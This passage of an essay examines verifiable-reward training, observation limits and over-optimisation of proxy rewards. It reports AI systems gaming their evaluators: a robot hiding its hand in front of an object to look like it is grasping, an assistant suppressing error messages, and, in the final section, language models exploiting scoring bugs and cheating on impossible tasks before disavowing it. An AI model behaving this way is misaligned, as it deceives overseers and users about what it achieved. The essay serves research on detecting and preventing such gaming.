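The problem can be fixed by letting the reward at the second doorway depend on which side the robot took at the first. This requires adding a memory of the first choice to the state, because no choice of numbers will work without that information. A verifier that judges a whole round at once would also avoid the problem. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient procedures that, for a given task in a finite environment, either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. The theorem does limit what reward can express, but engineers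 can often work around it, and it probably explains little of the trouble with current systems.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Many developers avoid the difficulty of stating a goal by picking tasks where a program can check the result. Engineers call training on these tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each, and training makes the better ones more likely. The program scores a sum by comparing the final number with an answer key, and software by running tests.

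In a common version, each answer's score is measured against the average of its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and the model shifts towards whatever it did in the two that worked. If all eight fail, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing. This happens in about 10% of groups when the success rate is one in four, and in more than 99% when it is one in a thousand. Even a perfect verifier is therefore of little use when a model almost never succeeds, which is one reason developers start from a model that has already learned from human text.

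Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Unlike an answer key, which would accept a lucky guess, a proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the rules.

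A verdict of right or wrong also omits useful information. *Experience Is More Than Reward* compares a failed software test, which shows that something is wrong, with an error message, which may show where, and with a colleague who can explain why. The error message and the colleague's explanation are observations, and a system that learned to use them could improve even if its definition of success stayed the same.

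### Is verifier's law a law?

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns the success of this kind of training into a general rule. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, like a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

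1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, beyond passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens the evidence a good deal. Even if checkability made no difference and AI simply improved at everything, researchers would still publish and share the tests they could mark, and AI would still solve those tests one after another.

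Wei argues that the law holds because fast and reliable checking lets a network make many informative updates. The arithmetic of the eight attempts supports him, but it also shows where the law should fail. Wei says that a pass-or-fail check can still yield a graded score when averaged over many examples. For a problem that nobody has ever solved, however, every attempt scores zero, so the average is also zero.

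Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of the law than benchmarks, because nobody selected them for being within a machine's reach. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 major open problems. Fortnow notes that these were under 10% of the problems the AI received, so it must have failed on more than 3,000. A correct proof of any of those would have been about as easy to check as the proofs it found. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, has a checkable answer too, but Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon (Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

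So checkability makes training easier, possibly much easier, but the law looks too strong because other differences between tasks affect difficulty at least as much. The cleanest test would take one task and change only how well a program can check it. One way to do this, which Wei mentions, is to write an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were a long way from an AI system that could take one of his papers, fill in the details of the proofs and verify them. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that less than five years later, AI was finding the proofs itself.

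The first concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list comes out true, where each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

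2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) also reports that a Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, that Anthropic released its own paper, and that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

The second result compares two formulas for a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large grids. The question of whether they could do the same for permanents using only additions and multiplications, called VP versus VNP, had been open since the 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) sets out Anthropic's proof, also checked in Lean, that an n-by-n permanent needs at least 2^Ω((log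 n)^(4/3)) operations. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) outgrows k log n for every k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI also proved that VP and VNP are different.

These results are the best evidence for the view that success criteria are the limit. The systems had no bodies, cameras or sense of touch, but they worked in a field where a program can check success exactly, and they solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This makes it hard to argue that a machine needs a body to make discoveries.

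A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they intended. Stefan Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem for the weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the main bound only tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone solve real scheduling problems faster.

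Some of the advantage also comes from sorting good answers from bad, which is separate from learning. A system that gives wrong answers nine times in ten can still be very valuable if a program picks out the correct ones. Without that program, the system would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell which answers were correct.

### What else mathematics makes easy

Mathematics gives a system a perfect criterion of success, but it also removes the need for senses. When a program works in Lean, the text in front of it contains everything relevant to the next step. Sutton added in the 2026 interview that the rules of games and mathematics are known, so the program doesn't have to learn what its actions will do. Attempts are also fast and inexpensive, and the program can learn from centuries of written mathematics. Theorem provers and household robots differ in all these ways at once, and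 both camps would have predicted the theorem provers' faster progress.

More informative cases would separate the two conditions:

| | A program can check the result | Checking takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains everything relevant | Proving a theorem | Writing a good essay |
| The task needs touch | Lighting a match | Helping a frail person out of bed gently |

The theorem and the frail person differ in both the senses required and the clarity of the success criteria, so comparing them can't tell the two explanations apart. Lighting a match is a more useful test. A cheap light sensor could confirm the flame, yet robots with the accuracy that Holson describes would struggle to light the match, which favours the view that the senses are the limit. The test doesn't fully separate the explanations, because a robot can strike only one match at a time, so the task fails Wei's third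 condition.

All the facts and arguments in an essay can be given to an AI system as text, but Wei notes that checking every statement may take longer than writing the essay. If a model improves more slowly at essays than at proofs, the reason is unlikely to be that it lacks a camera or a sense of touch.

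## Checking whether the system can observe success at all

A light sensor can confirm that a match is burning because lit and unlit matches give it different readings. The first check on any system is whether success and failure at its task also produce different readings. An engineer can list pairs of outcomes, one a success and one a failure, and check whether the verifier would receive different observations for the two outcomes in each pair.

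### Pairs of outcomes

Leaving noise aside, let O(s) be everything the verifier receives when the true outcome is s, and let f be the success criterion, so the reward is r = f(O(s)). If O(s₁) = O(s₂) for a success s₁ and a failure s₂, then f(O(s₁)) = f(O(s₂)) for any f. A cleverer rule, a larger model or more training examples would change f but could not give the two outcomes different rewards.

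With noisy sensors, two outcomes are indistinguishable if each possible reading is equally likely under both. Partial overlap is probably more common. If half of all failures give the same readings as a success, a verifier that accepts every success must also accept those failures.

O(s) should cover the whole record of an attempt, because a video of pouring into an opaque cup can show whether the pour succeeded when the last image can't.

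People tend to list the failures they have already seen, so examples can help them think of others. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe four situations in which models that judge robot videos can go wrong. The robot may make the right motion without the intended effect, such as wiping a table without removing the stain. It may put an object in the wrong place, or achieve the result and then lose it. The decisive moment may also happen out of the camera's view. For 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks, they labelled whether each view contained enough evidence to judge the task. More than a third of the single-camera views did not, so an engineer should repeat the check for each camera.

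### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and the robot trains on that reward. About 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour, produced a more graceful backflip than a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

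A robot being trained to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Evaluators judging from the camera's view approved, and training reinforced this behavior.

The evaluators presumably knew what grasping was, and their instructions were similar to those for the backflip. But a backflip is obvious from one viewpoint, whereas in a flat image a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This changed what the evaluators saw, not the definition of success. Better senses for the robot would not have helped, because it was already earning approval by holding its hand in front of the ball. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot fooled evaluators before or after the change, so the case is good evidence that this fault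 occurs but little evidence of how common it is.

### Where the second camera's images go

It matters which part of the system receives a new observation. In an invented example, a robot can either try to grasp an object or just hover near it. Grasping succeeds, and looks successful, 60% of the time. Hovering never succeeds but looks successful 90% of the time. Training the robot to look successful therefore favours hovering, which reduces its true success rate to zero.

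The team adds a second camera at the side, which exposes hovering in 80% of the cases the first camera misses. If the criterion requires both views to look right, hovering's apparent success rate drops to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 18%. Honest grasping still scores 60%, provided the side camera never rejects a real grasp. Suppose the side view also helps the robot aim, so honest grasping succeeds 75% of the time when the policy receives that view.

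| Where the new images go | Score for grasping | Score for hovering | Training favours | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | 90% | Hovering | 0% |
| Only to the policy | 75% | 90% | Hovering | 0% |
| Only to the criterion | 60% | 18% | Grasping | 60% |
| To both | 75% | 18% | Grasping | 75% |

In the second row, the robot could grasp better than before but is still not rewarded for doing so. A team that stopped there might wrongly conclude that cameras were not the limit, because it had connected the camera to the wrong part of the system.

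If the side camera exposes a share d of the hovering, hovering scores 0.9(1 − d). That is below grasping's 0.6 whenever d is above one third, so the camera doesn't have to be very good. However, the 80% applies to how the robot hovered before the change. If the robot can find a position that looks like a grasp from both cameras, its score for hovering will climb back towards 90%, so the team needs to measure d again after training.

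David Blackwell proved in 1951 that a more informative observation never lowers the best achievable value of the objective being optimised. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. Two cameras are more informative than one of them alone, because you can always ignore the other. The result holds because anyone with the richer observation can discard the extra part and act as before. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that an observation which is at least as good for every possible objective must be more informative in this sense.

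The guarantee covers only the objective being optimised. In the second row of the table, that objective is apparent success, and its best achievable value stays at 90% while true success stays at zero. The theorem also leaves many sensors unranked. A camera and a touch sensor each detect things the other misses, so which is better depends on the task.

Because a verifier's objective is a correct verdict, an extra camera can't make the best possible verifier worse, though it can make actual verifiers worse. Liang and colleagues found that five judging models with a separate input for each camera all improved when they received several views, while another model, which received the views tiled into a single picture, did slightly worse. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports that on real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, a judge with separate inputs was 83.9% accurate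 with one view and 92.8% accurate with several, largely because one camera loses track of objects when something blocks its view.

### When people judge what they cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a general theory of cases like the hovering hand. Let G be the true return from some course of events, and let G_obs be the return that the evaluator expects after seeing only part of it. Two errors are possible:

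- overestimation, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Training on the evaluator's choices pushes G_obs upward. Suppose this favours a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the top score. The paper proves that, if each course of events always produces the same observations, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the best policy. In deceptive inflation, the favoured policy looks better and evaluators overestimate it more on average. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate it less, but it has a lower true return. Hovering is an example of deceptive inflation. If a successful grasp is worth 1, evaluators overestimate hovering by 0.9 on average and do not overestimate honest grasping.

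In the paper's examples, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only the log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, try to install it with error messages visible, or try with them suppressed. If the log doesn't mention the package, the assistant may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed silently. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, skipping 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6.

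A trusting user who thinks an empty log hides a failure half the time values it at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error, so training favours hiding errors. A suspicious user who puts the chance at 90% values the empty log at −5.4, and training no longer favours hiding errors. But this user also gives −5.4 to an honest decision to skip the package, because skipping leaves the same empty log. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, an open attempt is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. The assistant should skip it, yet training favours the attempt because −3.5 is higher than −5.4. This is overjustification, since the assistant does work that isn't worth doing to avoid looking dishonest. Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace one fault with the other, and the paper's experiments with simulated users produced both.

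Modelling the evaluator's limits helps somewhat. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what the evaluator believes after each observation, comparisons can't reveal changes to the reward that average out under those beliefs. An example is exchanging the values of broken and neatly stacked dishes when the evaluator sees only a closed cupboard. In four simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the policy still hid errors. The problems were very small and the program knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, so the same correction would be much harder to make for real people.

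*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If a person approves of a clip because the hand seems to be holding the ball, the system should count that as approval of holding the ball, even if the hand was hovering. The paper describes beliefs as lists of features, such as "ball held", and proves when feedback is enough to recover the evaluator's values. One sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the clips that combinations of them can reproduce the features of everything that might happen. If a person never recognizes hovering, their feedback can show that they consider grasping good, but not how bad they would consider hovering.

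The proposal is attractive but remains theoretical, and it still requires the missing observation. The learning system can't attribute approval to grasping rather than hovering unless it has data showing that the hand was hovering. A simulator records the hand's position exactly, but a real workshop may not.

Evaluators may also have to judge an action before its consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) argues that feedback goes wrong in much the same way when people are uncertain about later consequences, and proposes showing them a simulation of those consequences before asking for their judgement. This can help only to the extent that the simulation predicts the important consequences correctly.

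### A robot that closes its eyes

The hovering robot blocked the evaluators' view, but a robot can also block its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn a high reward by closing its eyes.

Comparing pairs of situations shows that the criterion is partly at fault. A clean office with the camera open gives a picture of a clean floor, while a dirty office with the camera covered gives a black picture, so a better rule could reward only pictures of clean floors. But the robot could then point its camera at one clean corner all day. If it never enters a room, its pictures are the same whether that room is clean or dirty, and no rule based on them can tell the difference.

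Amodei and colleagues point out that some reward based on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. One way to build it is to pay the expected value of the true reward R given the full history h of actions and observations:

r̂(h) = E[R(s) | h]

If the robot sees five messes, removes two and covers its camera, the current picture shows no mess, but the history implies that three remain. Covering the camera therefore earns nothing. This still follows the rule about identical observations, because identical histories receive the same reward, averaged over all the situations that could have produced them. The equivalence holds only for average performance, and the robot may still do worse than one that could see every room.

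The expectation is hard to compute because someone has to model how messes appear, spread and disappear while nobody is looking. Amodei and colleagues say that such a reward is often prohibitively hard to use. A cap on the maximum reward is much easier to add, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes.

### Signs in the logs

The most obvious sign of trouble is rewards that rise while inspections of the real results show no improvement. This can happen because the verifier lacks data it needs, or because its criterion rewards the wrong thing even with complete data. To narrow down the cause, one person can judge a sample of attempts using only the data the verifier received, while another inspects the actual outcomes. If the first person approves attempts that the second finds to be failures, the data probably lack the decisive fact. If the first person spots the failures, the verifier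 had the evidence and either misread it or applied a bad rule.

Another useful check is whether high scores cluster in records with gaps, such as a blocked view, missing frames or an empty error log. If these records become more common during training, the system may be learning to avoid observation. In the software example, the logs would contain fewer entries as the scores rose.

Another sign that a system may not be able to observe success is that its verdict depends on the camera. Liang and colleagues had a judge assess whether a robot was making progress, and found that changing the main camera altered the verdict more often than rerunning the same input did. Reruns are a useful baseline because some variation between them is normal.

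A confident score doesn't show that the verifier observed anything. None of the 27 judges that Liang and colleagues tested had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. When given views with no evidence about the task, most judges that compared two images at a time still reported progress. A team can easily test its own verifier for this problem by giving it recordings with the decisive part removed. The verifier should report that the evidence is insufficient, or at least give a lower confidence.

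### Missing data or misread data

When a verifier accepts a failed attempt, adding a sensor is only one possible repair. Lang and Forré distinguish between an evaluator who lacks access to what happened and one who lacks the ability to interpret it. For example, someone with the complete text of a proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

*RoboReward* (2026) gives two examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, misreading its data. The model had to score a robot's attempt to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. It gave full marks, although the final frame shows the monkey held above the towel. It also gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully pulled a drawer open. A person can see both mistakes in the same frames, so another camera would not be the obvious fix.

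Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *SOLE-R1* that better interpretation can make a large difference. They trained a model to describe what had changed between video frames and then estimate progress towards the goal. Robots that started with random movements and learned only from this model's scores succeeded at 24 of 40 tasks. With strong competing models as judges, they succeeded at fewer than ten. All these judges worked from video, so a good part of the improvement probably came from interpreting the video better.

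Sometimes a sensor has recorded the decisive fact but the success check never uses it. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that either passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. For each task, he kept 500 attempts that the robot's own check, which used only data from its joints, had logged as successes. Of these, 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had actually failed. He then trained one detector on the joints' velocities and another on the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. On attempts held back for testing, they caught these shares of the false successes:

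| Task | Joint data | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

For the peg, the natural fix is to let the success check read the camera. The test is a good model for other systems because it needs only recordings with known outcomes and a simple detector for each sensor. But the detector for joint data probably did better than it would on a real robot. It relied on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which Bedi expects would be hidden by sensor noise, and the simulator had none. The program controlling the arm also knew the peg's true position, so the arm's movements may have contained clues that would be absent with another controller. The test could also underestimate a sensor, because a detector that finds nothing may just be too simple.

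Liang and colleagues measured the effect of missing evidence more directly by showing judges the same moments from a sufficient view and a poorer one. They scored each judge on how well it recognized progress and setbacks, where 1 is perfect. The poorer view lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.618 to 0.557 and that of RynnValue-8B, a specialized robot judge, from 0.570 to 0.441. The loss is substantial, but even with a sufficient view, the best published score in this comparison was 0.618. So when these judges follow a task from moment to moment, misreading the evidence seems to be a bigger problem than missing evidence. They do better at ranking finished attempts, and the best of them picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time.

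The choice of repair follows from where the decisive fact was lost:

| What happened to the decisive fact | Example | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor recorded it clearly | A hand in front of an object | Add or move a sensor, or put depth markings in the scene |
| A sensor recorded it, but the verifier did not receive it | A badly inserted peg that passes a check of the joints | Connect the sensor to the verifier |
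| The verifier received it and misread it | A toy held above a towel | Retrain or replace the verifier |

Even in the first case, the robot may not need new hardware, because it can sometimes act to get the evidence. It could lift the object and turn it in front of the camera, which adds a few seconds to each attempt. If the hand was only hovering, it would come up empty. A complete view also does not help a household robot that can see every shelf but cannot work out which one is "the top shelf".

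## Checking whether the success criterion rewards what was wanted

A verifier with enough information to distinguish success from failure may still give the failure a higher score. The second check is therefore to find the highest-scoring behaviour and ask whether people want it. Average behaviour matters less, because training moves the system away from it and towards whatever scores highest.

### How selection spoils a good proxy

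The simplest way to optimize is to have a model write n answers, score them all and keep the best, which engineers call best-of-n sampling. Suppose a shop's assistant writes three kinds of answer to customers, and a program scores them:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| Confident invention | 1% | 2 | 0 |

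Over the assistant's ordinary answers, the proxy and the true score have a correlation of 0.92, which most teams would consider good. The kept answer is correct if at least one of the n answers is correct and none is an invention. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ, which rises from 39% for a single answer to 91% for the best of eight. It then drops to 37% for the best of 100 and below 1% for the best of 500, because by then the program nearly always has an invention to choose. The kept answer's average proxy score keeps rising as n increases.

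The correlation of 0.92 applies to the answers the assistant usually gives, but heavy selection keeps only unusual ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines a proxy's correlation relative to a base policy, meaning the behaviour before optimization. It counts a later policy as gaming the reward if that policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that standard, choosing the best of 100 answers is gaming, because it scores 37% and the base policy scores 39%. Choosing the best of 50 scores 61%, so it is not gaming, although stopping at eight would have been much better.

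Many imperfect proxies do no such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the true score does, so selecting by it is harmless. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out a case with random error, where the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer with a proxy score 4 points above average has a true score about 2 points above average. The improvement is smaller than the proxy indicates, but more selection still never makes things worse.

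True performance falls only if the errors favour the same answers that selection favours, as the assistant's inventions do. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a proxy as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is another feature that people happened to reward in their past choices, and α is the weight on q. For the shop's assistant, s might be a confident tone.

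### What happens to whatever the criterion omits

A criterion can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes, the robot's criterion covers only some of them, and resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be increased indefinitely.

Their example is a service that recommends posts. Its designers value ad revenue, good engagement, diverse content and the community's well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers score only those. Suppose each of these starts at 1 and each of the other two at 7, with nothing able to fall below zero:

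| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For a while the service improves by both measures. Then the proxy keeps rising while the true total falls below its starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If well-being were still above its minimum, the service could reduce it slightly, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing. This does little harm if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which any fixed, incomplete criterion eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must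 be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The model also shows why the criterion works at first. An attribute's "sensitivity" is how much value people gain from it per unit of the shared resource, which in this example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so it makes sense to score only revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. Past that point, the service needs a different criterion, even though the first one was not a mistake.

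To remedy this, the designers can either require the system to leave the omitted attributes as they are or periodically replace the criterion with one that covers whatever currently matters most. In the model, replacing the criterion works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Neither remedy is easy in practice. Holding the omitted attributes constant, for example, requires a way to detect changes in things that nobody listed.

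The theorems describe the result of unlimited optimization, so they don't show that a given system has reached it. A robot that drops most of what it picks up can usually improve its score without taking anything from anyone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy, unless people convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information allows some proxy to improve on present performance.

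### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Their measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimized model gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the starting model was, and then average over its answers:

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

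If the new model always gives one answer that the old one gave 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n = 1,000.

Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which trained smaller reward models to serve as proxies, and it supplied the "true" score. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

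true score = d(a − bd)

where a is the initial rate of gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's faults take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10.

Those round numbers show the shape of the curve but not a realistic scale. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each question, but the experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. A worse proxy, with b = 0.2, would peak at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 answers, with a true score of only 1.25. The formula did impressively predict the results up to n = 60,000, even though Gao and colleagues had seen results only up to n = 1,000 when they chose it.

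Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the curve's rise and fall.

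Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n, the true score changes direction at most once. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They nevertheless call the rise and fall inevitable, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats this. Where the score does rise and then fall, Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the "hacking threshold". They give an algorithm for finding it, but the algorithm needs some answers with known true scores.

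Whether a safeguard works depends on the kind of errors in the proxy. Developers often penalize a model for its KL divergence from the starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution. The model can then raise its score greatly by giving a few very overrated answers slightly more often, which barely changes the divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested a different safeguard on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With ordinary best-of-n, which samples n answers and picks the one with the highest score, results improved and then worsened as n grew. Subtracting an estimate of each score's uncertainty before choosing kept the results improving.

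The most useful addition for a team with a limited budget comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons behind the proxy, as well as on K, the permitted KL divergence. They proved that, in a simplified model, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles ln M, which raises this limit by only about 41%. Letting K grow much beyond ln M gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

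To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, against 80.3% for √M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns much more strongly than it supports this exact law. If returns also diminish steeply for comparisons made by people, which the researchers have not tested, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will be a slow way to repair a criterion.

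### Better senses under a wrong criterion

If the criterion is wrong, better observation might just help the system pursue the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, came close to testing this directly. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulations, trained policies of different sizes on each, and compared the proxy reward with the true one. Depending on the simulation, the policy controls a few cars among human drivers, sets social-distancing rules for Covid, chooses insulin doses for a diabetic patient, or plays the Atari game Riverraid.

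| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Too small a penalty for ill health | No | No |
| Covid | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
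| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The average-speed proxy shows how a sudden fall happens. Small networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most vehicles were already on the highway, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

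A correlation check would have missed most of these failures. In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward, even for fully trained policies. The correlation was negative only for the average-speed proxy.

The insulin result depends on whose interests define the true reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse from the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might consider it an improvement.

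The runs that varied how much the policy could observe used the Covid simulation. The policy sees only test results, not the true number of infections, so testing more of the population gives it better information. The proxy covered infections and the severity of restrictions, while the true reward also included political cost. Pan and colleagues reasoned that better-informed policies would be better optimizers. In their other experiments, better optimizers often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. With more testing, the true reward did fall slightly, but the proxy reward showed no clear change.

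This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which applies only to the objective being optimized. A plausible explanation is that better-informed policies tightened restrictions before the public could see a reason for them, as the larger networks did in the same simulation. But the effect was small and came from one simulation with one flawed proxy, and Pan and colleagues report no matching run with a correct criterion. The result is some evidence that better senses can fail to help when the criterion is wrong, and weak evidence that they do harm.

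They also varied how finely the traffic policy could control its cars' acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This matters for the embodiment argument because a better body often allows more precise actions. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under the smooth-movement proxy, which had looked harmless when only network size changed. A criterion that passes at one level of ability therefore needs checking again after the system improves.

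### How often current models game their tests

Large language models now game their success criteria in ordinary engineering tasks, though many seem to have learned that nobody wants this. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the evaluation group's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating. Better information about what users wanted would not obviously have helped, so these cases support the view that success criteria are the limit.

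The measured rates vary widely. A digest titled *Reward Hacking* gives figures from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which tested models on tasks with no legitimate solution:

| Model | Task | Usual prompt | Prompt against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
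| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer's screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Anthropic has released newer models since, so these are not the latest rates. A model can't score honestly on an impossible task, so such tasks are a good test of whether it will cheat but a poor measure of how often it cheats in normal work.

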